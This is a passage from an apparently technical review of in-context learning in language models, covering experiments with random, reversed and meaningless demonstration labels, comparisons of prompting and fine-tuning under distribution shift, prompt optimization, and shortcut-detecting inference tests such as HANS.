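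More direct evidence comes from giving language models the regression problem as text. *Decoding In-Context Learning* (2023) describes prompts that list points on a line, such as (0.86, 22.2) and (0.44, 13.8), and ask for the missing coordinate of another point. Two points determine the line, here y = 20x + 5, so a third would not help an exact method. The two models tested kept improving as the number of points rose from two towards eight. So they were using the demonstrations, but with a less exact method than least squares.

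Zhang, Zhang and Liu tested for their capacity effect in 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by flipping some of the demonstration labels in a two-way classification task. The largest fraction of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70% was 0.44 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.59 for the one with 3 billion. Some reported fractions exceed 0.5, the stated upper limit of the test, so the exact values are doubtful. Across all 21 models, the fraction correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on unflipped prompts, which suggests that it largely reflects how accurate each model already was. When half the labels are flipped at random, the demonstrations no longer indicate which label belongs to which kind of input. A model that still gets 70% right must be relying on what it learned in training, so this robustness is better evidence of task recognition than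 of regression-style learning from the prompt.

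## Examples with random or reversed labels

Unlike the bare numbers in a regression prompt, the labels in an ordinary classification prompt are words such as "positive", and a language model has learned from its training text which reviews go with which word. If an experimenter changes the labels but not the reviews, this creates a rule shift between training and the prompt, and the model's answers show whether training or the prompt had more influence.

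Suppose the task is to judge film reviews and the test item is "A dull, noisy sequel".

| Labels in the prompt | "A warm, funny film" | "Two hours I want back" | What the answer to the test item can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | Little, since task recognition and task learning both lead to "negative" |
| Random | coin toss | coin toss | Whether the model needs correct pairs to do well |
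| Reversed | negative | positive | Whether training ("negative") or the prompt ("positive") prevails |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | Whether the model can work out from the pairs that "bar" goes with complaints |

With two possible labels, assigning them at random leaves about half correct, so random labels are an easier test than reversed ones. Some experimenters mark reversed-label answers against the original labels, and others mark them against the reversed labels. A model that fully adopts the reversal scores near 0% under the first method and near 100% under the second.

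### The small loss from random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets. They ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Each prompt normally held 16 demonstrations. The researchers queried every model in two ways, so the paper counts 12 models. The direct method compares the probability of each label given the input, and the channel method compares the probability of the input given each label.

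Replacing the demonstrations' correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When every label was wrong, MetaICL, a small model given extra training in using demonstrations, still kept 92% of the improvement that demonstrations bring in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

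Other changes to the demonstrations did more damage. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points for most of the model and method combinations they tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels were about as bad as no demonstrations, or worse. Shifting the inputs within the prompt could therefore lower scores more than using wrong labels from the right set.

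Min and colleagues concluded from this that their models did not learn new tasks if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels from the prompt, but did if it includes adapting to the kind of input, the set of labels and the format.

### The loss measured task by task

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* mostly gives averages over datasets. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) objects that these hide very different cases. With GPT-J on one hate-speech dataset, accuracy with correct labels and accuracy with entirely wrong ones differed by as much as 80 points. To compare datasets, the paper fits a line

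accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · s,

where s is the percentage of demonstrations with the correct label and β₁ is the sensitivity to labels. Over 17 classification datasets, β₁ came to as much as 0.309. At that slope, switching from correct labels to coin tosses in a two-label task costs about 15 points. Single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

A second measure asks how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

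GLER = (acc(correct) − acc(random)) / (acc(correct) − acc(no demonstrations)).

If a model scores 55% without demonstrations, 80% with correct labels and 75% with random ones, the ratio is 0.2. If the score with random labels is 60% instead, the ratio is 0.8. The ratio becomes unstable when demonstrations hardly help, because its denominator is then close to zero.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of setup. The channel method is less sensitive to labels than the direct method, and the reply used accuracy where Min and colleagues had used an F1 score for classification. The models also struggled on the least sensitive datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels had little room to lower performance. Conversely, random labels can overstate sensitivity when one class is much more common, because they change the class proportions, which can lower accuracy regardless of how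 inputs and labels are paired. With balanced demonstrations on five such datasets, sensitivity fell but was still 0.308 for GPT-J. The two papers' data conflict less than their titles suggest, since Min and colleagues also report a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial news sentences.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it depends only on which label the model rates most probable. If random labels reduce the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.60, accuracy stays the same, but the log likelihood (the logarithm of that probability) falls by 0.46. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured both for every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. For their most capable model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, random labels lowered the average log likelihood on all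 nine tasks, by between 0.04 and 0.80. The drop grew as demonstrations were added, so a test with only 16 understates it.

### Reversed labels and model size

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class and scored answers against the original labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels reversed to 22.5% with all reversed. It therefore gave the reversed label on 77.5% of items. Had it switched every answer it gave when no labels were reversed, it would have scored 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models, up to 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance, and smaller models barely changed their answers. The researchers concluded that the ability to override training emerges with scale.

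Meaningless labels gave a similar pattern. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, had mixed effects. On meaningless labels, the tuned PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored 9.6 points higher than the untuned one. But no tuned PaLM followed reversed labels often enough to fall below chance, while an untuned one fell to 31%. Instruction tuning does not always prevent models from following reversed labels, since text-davinci-002 did so and was also instruction-tuned. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as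 labels largely restored this ability, although the fine-tuning data contained no reversed labels.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the reversal test on base and chat models and found that larger models still followed the reversed labels more than smaller ones did. But Kossen and colleagues dispute that small models ignore reversed labels, because even models with 7 billion parameters learned them to some extent in their tests. The models were less confident with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, spreading their predictions more widely, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing this gap. Telling the model about the reversal helped at first but made no difference after many demonstrations.

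Kossen and colleagues conclude from this that demonstrations cannot overcome the lasting effect of preferences from training. Their short prompts weaken this conclusion, because the input limits of 2023 models kept the researchers from testing whether several times as many demonstrations would have closed the gap.

### Task recognition and task learning as separate measurements

Pan, Gao and colleagues turned the two explanations of in-context learning into conditions that an experimenter can compare. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a model that only recognizes the task satisfies

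p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

The prediction for a new input x depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired, so shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would not change it.

Pan and colleagues tested task recognition with random labels. To test task learning, they used numbers, letters or symbols as labels and removed every description of the task from the prompt. They also randomly reassigned these abstract labels to the classes for each prompt, because even "0" turned out to have negative connotations. Across 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. With random labels and eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, already scored about 10 points above chance. Accuracy with abstract labels started lower but rose with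 model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model were as accurate with abstract labels as with correct, natural ones. Accuracy rose less steeply for inference between sentences than for sentiment.

Pan and colleagues concede that success with abstract labels might be an advanced kind of recognition. A model could recognize from the reviews that the task is about sentiment and then only have to work out whether "1" means praise or complaint. Two classes and two symbols allow only two assignments, so the prompt supplies one bit of new information, as it does with reversed labels.

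Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, therefore altered the inputs instead, replacing part of the vocabulary with unrelated words. In the reversible version, "school" becomes "apple" everywhere, so a reader could in principle work out the code. In the irreversible version, each occurrence of "school" becomes a different random word. The unchanged words help the model recognize the task equally in both versions, so the difference in accuracy measures learning from the prompt.

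| Llama 3.1 8B | Irreversible | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, 20 demonstrations | 64.7% | 72.3% |
| Product reviews, 50 demonstrations | 72.5% | 82.6% |
| Film reviews, 20 demonstrations | 58.3% | 63.1% |
| Choosing a pronoun's referent, 20 demonstrations | 53.7% | 55.5% |

The differences are modest but appear in most combinations of model and dataset, and they were no larger in a model with 70 billion parameters. They do not prove that the model deciphers the text. If "today" replaces "love" throughout, a model can learn that "today" goes with praise without recovering the original word. The model would still be learning from the prompt, but it would be learning a simpler rule.

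*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate attention heads for task recognition and task learning. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. Recognition heads draw more on the demonstration labels, while learning heads draw more on the test item. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

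### Repeats with newer models

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight demonstrations.

| Dataset | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Answers that follow the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2 labels) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
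| Duplicate questions (2 labels) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| Sentence inference (3 labels) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |
| News topics (4 labels) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

The paper's "semantic override" rate of exactly zero does not support its main claim that small models cannot flip their labels. The metric counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracies are more informative. On film reviews, eight reversed demonstrations flipped about half the answers, even though the prompt still opened with an instruction to classify the sentiment. On news topics, about 35% of answers fitted neither the true labels nor the reversed ones, so the demonstrations had disrupted the model's classification rather than taught it the reversed rule. On duplicate questions, demonstrations with every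 label wrong raised accuracy by 31 points, which is hard to explain except by task recognition.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters, including models built on an alternative to attention, learned reversed labels on tasks that depend on the text in the prompt. The size threshold that Jerry Wei and colleagues reported is therefore not correct as they stated it. Models still have difficulty with reversed labels on harder tasks. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the model had to judge whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point and answer "no" when it does. Prompting alone did badly, while fine-tuning did much better.

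Experiments with longer prompts give some reason to think that more examples could help models learn reversed labels. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 128 demonstrations of an unusual persona. The models' answers changed little at first, then switched quickly and levelled off. If models learn reversed labels in the same way, their answers may change little in a short prompt because it ends before the switch.

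The small loss from random labels does not replicate reliably either. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) asked models to choose which of four animals a description matched. For descriptions of dogs, random labels lowered accuracy from 78% to 73% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 78% to 46% for Pythia-1B. When all eight demonstrations had the same wrong label, accuracy was 0%. This is less surprising given that eight demonstrations labeled "cat" also fit the rule "always say cat".

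Liu then used five nonsense words as labels in a task with two animals. The models placed 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as evidence that models retrieve from the demonstrated labels instead of inferring a task. But a model that inferred the task from the prompt as written would also answer with one of the five words, so the result fits both views. It also agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that the set of labels matters a great deal. Kossen and colleagues had found that order matters too, by changing the rule midway through a prompt. In Liu's test, one correctly labelled demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came just before the test item, but had no effect at the start of the prompt.

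Demonstrations can also lead vision-language models to depart from their training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that 16 demonstrations greatly raised the probability of the right answer on counterfactual images, which contradict what the model learned in training, and left it largely unchanged on real images. The demonstrations had correct labels, so they may have led the model to rely on the image instead of its training, without teaching it a new rule.

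Most of these label tests take the model's answer immediately, so they don't show how reasoning models behave. A reasoning model might write down that the labels are reversed and apply the reversal, or it might conclude that the user made a mistake. Testing this requires a control with correct demonstrations, because those can also lower accuracy. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave five reasoning models demonstrations with long written reasoning. Accuracy fell for all five on the 2025 AIME and on a set of hard science questions, and it fell further as the number of demonstrations rose.

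### Does a small loss mean that nothing is learned?

Random labels cannot settle this, as a simple calculation shows. Before reading the prompt, a learner that does use the pairs might consider the ordinary rule 1,000 times as likely as the reversed one and expect three in four labels to follow the true rule. Each correctly labelled demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of the ordinary rule by 3, and each wrongly labelled one divides them by 3.

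With 16 random labels, the right and wrong ones mostly cancel. The learner adopts the reversed rule only if at least 12 of the 16 are wrong, which happens in 3.8% of prompts. If it scores 90% under the ordinary rule and 10% under the reversed one, random labels lower its accuracy by about 3 points on average, close to the 2.6-point drop in Min and colleagues' classification tests. But the same learner would switch to the reversed rule after seven reversed demonstrations in a row.

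A model that starts with a strong expectation about the labels can therefore learn from the pairs and still lose little accuracy when the labels are random. Entirely wrong labels provide a better test, but only in classification with two labels. In multiple choice, a wrong answer can be any of the other options, so the wrong answers don't follow a rule that the model could learn. MetaICL's classification results suggest that it largely ignored the pairs, while those of text-davinci-002 show that it did not.

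The clearest counterexample uses a task that cannot have been in the training data. Kossen and colleagues had models identify who wrote each of a set of private messages between two of the paper's authors. Every model except one small Falcon model did better than chance, and the Llama 2 models became more accurate as the number of demonstrations rose. A model may have learned in training how to approach authorship questions in general, but it could learn how these two people write only from the prompt.

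How such learning works is less clear. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that accuracy on many datasets with large label sets kept rising up to thousands of demonstrations, whereas Min and colleagues had seen little gain beyond eight. The improvement did not depend on the model processing all the demonstrations together, which suggests that the model may look up similar examples more than it fits a general rule. De Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning meets a formal definition of learning but has limited ability to generalize to unseen tasks.

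## Question answering with prompted and fine-tuned models

A user who has solved examples of a task can put a few of them in the prompt or fine-tune a model on all of them. Awadalla and colleagues compared these options under distribution shift on question answering, where a model reads a passage and answers a question about it.

The reference data was SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Every model except the zero-shot ones learned the task from SQuAD training examples. The researchers tested the models on held-out SQuAD questions and on 15 other datasets, whose passages came from sources such as the New York Times, Reddit, Amazon reviews, medical articles and English exams from China. These are all natural shifts, because nobody altered the items to make a model fail.

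The score is F1, which gives partial credit. If P is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). For example, the correct answer to a SQuAD question about the number of student newspapers at Notre Dame is "three". A model that writes "three newspapers" has P = 0.5 and R = 1, so it scores 0.67. Part of a high SQuAD score may therefore come from learning how SQuAD answers are worded, which helps less on datasets with other conventions.

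### Which models lay above the line

The models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. Awadalla and colleagues plotted each model's F1 on SQuAD against its average F1 on the other 15 datasets, using logit axes, and fitted a baseline to the fully fine-tuned models. Effective robustness is a model's height above that baseline, so it is about zero for the fully fine-tuned models as a group.

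| Method | What changes in the model | Position relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights, plus a new output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage | On it |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | A small set of added or existing weights | No clear difference from changing all weights |
| Training designed for robustness (RXF, FreeLB) | All weights, with disturbances added during training | On it |
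| Fine-tuning on 16 to 1,024 examples, new output layer | All weights | Close to it |
| Fine-tuning on 16 to 1,024 examples, answer written as text | All weights, no new layer | Above it |
| In-context learning, one or four demonstrations | Nothing | Well above it |
| Zero-shot | Nothing | Well above it |

Almost every model did worse on the other datasets than on SQuAD. In many cases, SQuAD performance alone predicted the size of the drop. Among models fine-tuned with the new output layer, architecture made no difference, and size had little effect within the BERT and GPT-2 families.

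The paper shows the prompted models' advantage in plots, not as a single number. The closest number comes from comparing the best fine-tuned model on SQuAD with the best in-context model. The fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD, but the two had similar scores on the other datasets.

Some datasets didn't follow the average pattern. On a newer set of Wikipedia questions, no method lost much. On DROP, which requires arithmetic and other reasoning over a passage, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD, so a single straight line fits poorly. On SearchQA, a set of *Jeopardy!* questions with search results as passages, GPT-J and the largest OPT model were the only prompted models with an advantage. The in-context tests used at most 200 tokens of each test passage, which could leave out the answer. That can't fully explain the SearchQA result,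 because the zero-shot models also lost their advantage there.

### What a lower SQuAD score does to the comparison

A common explanation comes from image recognition. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image model CLIP, found that high effective robustness seemed to result from giving a model little training data specific to the test distribution, though this somewhat reduced accuracy on that distribution. A fully fine-tuned model makes at least two passes through SQuAD's training questions and can learn patterns specific to that dataset. The prompts in this comparison contained at most four of those questions, chosen at random rather than for their similarity to the test question.

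When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, performance on SQuAD rose and effective robustness fell. Fine-tuning could have damaged the models' general ability to answer questions, or it could have added skills that only help on SQuAD while leaving that ability intact. Only the first would make the models worse on other datasets.

A prompted model can have higher effective robustness than a fine-tuned model without answering more shifted questions correctly. On the line from the first section, OOD = 0.9 × ID − 10, a fine-tuned model that scores 90 on SQuAD scores 71 elsewhere. Suppose a prompted model scores 78 on SQuAD and also 71 elsewhere. The line predicts only 60.2 for it, so its effective robustness is +10.8 points. Its drop from SQuAD to the other sets is also smaller, at 7 points against 19, but a user with shifted questions would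 do equally well with either model. The best fine-tuned and best in-context models were in roughly this position, so the in-context model had effective robustness by the definition but gave no more correct answers on the shifted sets than the fine-tuned one.

SQuAD is in-distribution for a model fine-tuned on it, but it is just another test set for a zero-shot model, so the difference between a zero-shot model's SQuAD score and its other scores may only reflect how hard the datasets are. Shi and colleagues found the same mismatch in image models. Their remedy, a second reference set, would be hard to apply here because that set would have to match the web text the prompted models were trained on. That text may also include passages from any of the 16 datasets.

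Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, offer a way to separate shift from difficulty. They write two drops for a shift from domain A to domain B:

source drop = acc(A→A) − acc(A→B)

target drop = acc(B→B) − acc(A→B),

where A→B means that the examples come from A and the test items from B. If a model scores 90 on A and 75 on B, the source drop is 15. If training on B would have given 80 on B, the target drop is only 5. If it would have given 70, the target drop is −5, and B is simply harder. The comparison on SQuAD used the other 15 datasets only for testing, so it has no target drops.

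Calderon and colleagues measured both drops over more than 14,000 shifts in seven tasks, including question answering on six topics. Many large source drops came from moving to a harder domain. Fine-tuned models performed best within a domain, but prompted models often beat them across domains. This is evidence that prompted models can be more accurate under shift, which effective robustness alone could not show. Adding demonstrations improved accuracy within and across domains but could also slightly widen the drop, much as extra fine-tuning data did for the GPT models.

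### Comparing the same model both ways

Prompted and fine-tuned models often differ in size as well. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) object that the fine-tuned models in the SQuAD comparison had at most 1.5 billion parameters, while the prompted ones had up to 175 billion. They therefore compared the two methods on OPT models of seven sizes, using 16 examples for each method. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another (the datasets RTE and MNLI) and whether two questions mean the same. To test the first task under distribution shift, they used sentence pairs on which relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer.

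| Size of OPT model | Fine-tuning's lead on shifted items, examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 3 points | 1 point |
| 6.7 billion | 12 points | 9 points |
| 13 billion | 11 points | 8 points |
| 30 billion | −2 points | 0 points |

These are averages over ten draws of examples, and the fine-tuned checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) was chosen by its in-distribution accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generalizes as well as prompting or better. At 30 billion parameters, however, fine-tuning has no advantage in the table. Most smaller models given MNLI demonstrations scored about as well as they would have by always giving the more common answer, so at those sizes fine-tuning was mostly beating models that could barely do the task from a prompt. In a second family, Pythia, fine-tuning still led by 6 points at the largest size,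 12 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning did better when the researchers chose checkpoints by their accuracy on the shifted examples. This requires labelled shifted examples, but 50 were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones in a 13-billion-parameter model.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The fine-tuning in the table used few examples and no new output layer, and Awadalla and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned this way performed above their baseline. Mosbach and colleagues report that larger models did better on shifted items when given more training data. Effective robustness could still fall in that case, because accuracy on the reference data can rise faster than accuracy on the shifted items.

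### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies use invented material that can't have been in the model's pretraining data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset describes fictional celebrities. Some appear in the training set only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by the film she directed, and the test gives the description and four names to choose from.

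With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, and its accuracy was well below the 25% expected from guessing. It chose names that had come after a description in training, regardless of the description in the question. The explanation above requires a dataset quirk of this kind. This one clearly made the answers worse, since the model had scored near chance before fine-tuning without the dataset in the prompt.

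Prompting had a smaller advantage on reversed comparisons between nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), and nearly none when the data gave only one fact about the category being tested. Lampinen and colleagues also had the model write rephrasings of the training facts and inferences from them, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then matched or beat prompting in many of the tests. So ordinary fine-tuning failed partly because the training text never stated the facts in the form the test required. The main experiments used one model, which was not a reasoning model.

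Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used artificial languages instead. A grammar generates strings of symbols, and the model sees up to 1,024 of them without any instruction. The score is the chance that the model gives a correct string a higher probability than a string with a single edit that breaks the grammar, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper compares 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

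Fine-tuning did better than prompting in-distribution. All the fine-tuned models eventually scored above 0.99, while prompted model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78 with up to 32 demonstrations. Ghosh and colleagues also tested both methods out-of-distribution by changing between one and five rules of the grammar. The methods performed similarly on these tests, and both did well only when a single rule was changed.

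That tie is weak evidence about robustness, because changing the grammar is a rule shift and the examples contain no information about the new rules. A model that had learned the original language perfectly should reject many strings of the new one. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNLI, fine-tuning generalized better out of distribution, as Mosbach and colleagues had found.

They also object that the models in the SQuAD comparison were fine-tuned too briefly, for two to five passes through the data. SQuAD's training set is large enough that this is still a lot of training. More passes would change the result only if they raised scores on the other datasets beyond what the baseline predicts.

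### Prompts fitted too closely to one dataset

Prompting does not change a model's weights, but the prompt can still reflect quirks of a dataset. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, tested this with APE, which uses a language model to propose instructions from labelled examples and then searches for the one that scores best. They ran it with GPT-3.5 on 16 datasets from six tasks, without demonstrations in the final prompt.

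In three of the tasks, a prompt optimized on one dataset worked about as well on a second dataset as a prompt optimized on the second. In the other three, scores fell sharply for some pairs of datasets. The largest loss was within DROP, where a prompt optimized on questions with numerical answers scored 20.1 F1 on questions answered by a phrase, while a prompt optimized on phrase questions scored 63.1. A likely reason is that the first prompt told the model to give a number.

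Li and colleagues' own method, Generalized Prompt Optimization, assumes that the user has inputs from the target dataset but no labels for them:

1. Run the prompt generator on different parts of the labelled source data to get several prompts.
2. Have the model label each target input once with every prompt, and keep the most frequent label if enough of the prompts agree on it.
3. Mix the source examples with these newly labelled target examples and run APE again.

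The second step resembles self-consistency, but the votes come from different prompts instead of different chains of thought. The table gives scores on the target data for the single best prompt, except in the last column, which gives scores for one prompt written by a person.

| Source and target | APE on source | APE with unlabelled target inputs added | Generalized Prompt Optimization | APE on target with true labels | Human-written prompt |
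|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews to Flipkart reviews (accuracy) | 78.4 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| SocialIQA to OpenbookQA, both commonsense questions (accuracy) | 71.2 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.1 | 60.0 |
| DROP, numbers to phrases (F1) | 20.1 | 16.1 | 27.7 | 63.1 | 37.1 |

In the first two rows, showing the prompt generator the target inputs gave most of the gain, and the machine-made labels added little. Voting over several final prompts helped more on Flipkart, where it raised the method's accuracy to 84.5%. The improvement on DROP is shaky. Only 3.7% of the machine-made labels were exactly right, the score had a standard deviation of 12 points across five runs, and the human-written prompt did better.

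A prompt optimized on another dataset can outperform one optimized on the target data. On SocialIQA, the prompt optimized on OpenbookQA scored 79.9%, compared with 75.6% for SocialIQA's own. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenbookQA's more varied wording produced a more general instruction.

### ChatGPT in February 2023

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the 13 February 2023 version of the model, which OpenAI has since replaced. They used just over 2,000 test items and no demonstrations. On five tasks from AdvGLUE, which adds typing errors and distracting text, the attacks succeeded on 18% to 40% of items. On ANLI, a set of sentence pairs written to fool earlier models, the rate was 55%, compared with 67% for random guessing. ChatGPT had the lowest rate of the ten models on every task.

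Its lead was much smaller on the two datasets labelled out-of-distribution. On Flipkart product reviews, its F1 of 60.6 equalled that of DeBERTa-L, a model with 435 million parameters. On medical diagnosis, it scored 20.2 against 19.6 for text-davinci-003, a negligible difference on 100 patients. These figures show how well the models did on difficult sets, but the study has no matching in-distribution scores from which to calculate an accuracy gap.

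Wang and colleagues chose the two datasets because they appeared in 2022, after the period ChatGPT's training data was known to cover. They concede that product reviews and medical questions are common on the internet, so the model may have trained on very similar text. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same doubt about the Flipkart reviews, which may be less out-of-distribution for Mixtral models than for LLaMA models.

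## Language inference tests built to defeat shortcuts

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. SNLI and MNLI, two large training sets for the task, divide the non-entailed pairs into contradictions and neutral pairs, in which the hypothesis could be true or false.

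A model can classify the first pair correctly without working out who paid whom, by predicting entailment because every word of "The actor paid the judge" also appears in the premise. This shortcut usually works in MNLI's training data, where McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. They then built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), an adversarial test set for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The misleading sentence pairs that Mosbach and colleagues used to compare prompting with fine-tuning come from HANS.

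| Shortcut: answer "entailed" if the hypothesis... | Pair where this is right | Pair where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The judge was paid by the actor", so the actor paid the judge | "The actor was paid by the judge", so the actor paid the judge |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer", so tourists helped the lawyer | "The senator near the lawyer danced", so the lawyer danced |
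| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran", so the actor slept | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", so the actor slept |

In HANS, each shortcut has five templates for entailed pairs and five for non-entailed ones, and each template generates 1,000 pairs. A model that always answers "entailed" scores 50% on the whole set, so results are hard to interpret without separate accuracy figures for each label.

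McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four were nearly always right on entailed pairs but mostly scored below 10% on non-entailed ones. BERT scored 0% on non-entailed pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". HANS is also harder for people than MNLI, with crowd workers scoring 76% on a sample of it, against 92% for MNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so their errors did not come from these shortcuts. Three linguists averaged 97%.

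BERT's failure on HANS seems to come more from its training data than from its architecture. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS. But when they left entailed passive sentences out of the added data and kept the non-entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives. It had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, treating a passive premise as a sign of "not entailed".

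Accuracy on MNLI does not show which rule a model has learned. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared BERT models with similar MNLI scores and found that their accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary fine-tuning still scored only 9.5% on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, despite scoring 84.6% on MNLI. Training it to discount shortcuts that the paper's method had found raised accuracy on those pairs to 54.3%, though with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs.

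### Demonstrations that fit two rules

A prompted model has not been fine-tuned on MNLI, but a few demonstrations can also fit both a shortcut and the intended rule. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, chose demonstrations for which this was always so. For an item x, let s(x) = 1 if the syntactic rule gives the right output, and p(x) = 1 if a shortcut based on word position does. Then

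demonstrations and in-distribution test items: s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 1

out-of-distribution test items: s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 0.

Test items are classed as in-distribution or out-of-distribution relative to the prompt. A model that uses the syntactic rule scores 100% on both kinds, while one that uses the shortcut scores 100% in-distribution and 0% out-of-distribution.

One of their tasks is to turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "have") to the front. The syntactic rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, while the shortcut moves whichever auxiliary comes first.

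| | Demonstration | Out-of-distribution item |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn. | My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks. |
| Main auxiliary moved | Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn? | Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks? |
| First auxiliary moved | The same question | Have my zebras that admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks? |

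In the demonstration, the main auxiliary is also the first one. In the other statement, the first "have" belongs to the clause about the newt, so the two rules give different questions. The scoring program checks only the first word of the output.

The second task is to change past-tense verbs to the present. In the demonstrations, the nouns in each sentence are either all singular or all plural, so making the verb agree with the subject or with the nearest noun gives the same correct answer. In "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras", agreement with the subject, "yak", gives "entertains", while agreement with the nearest noun, "ravens", gives "entertain".

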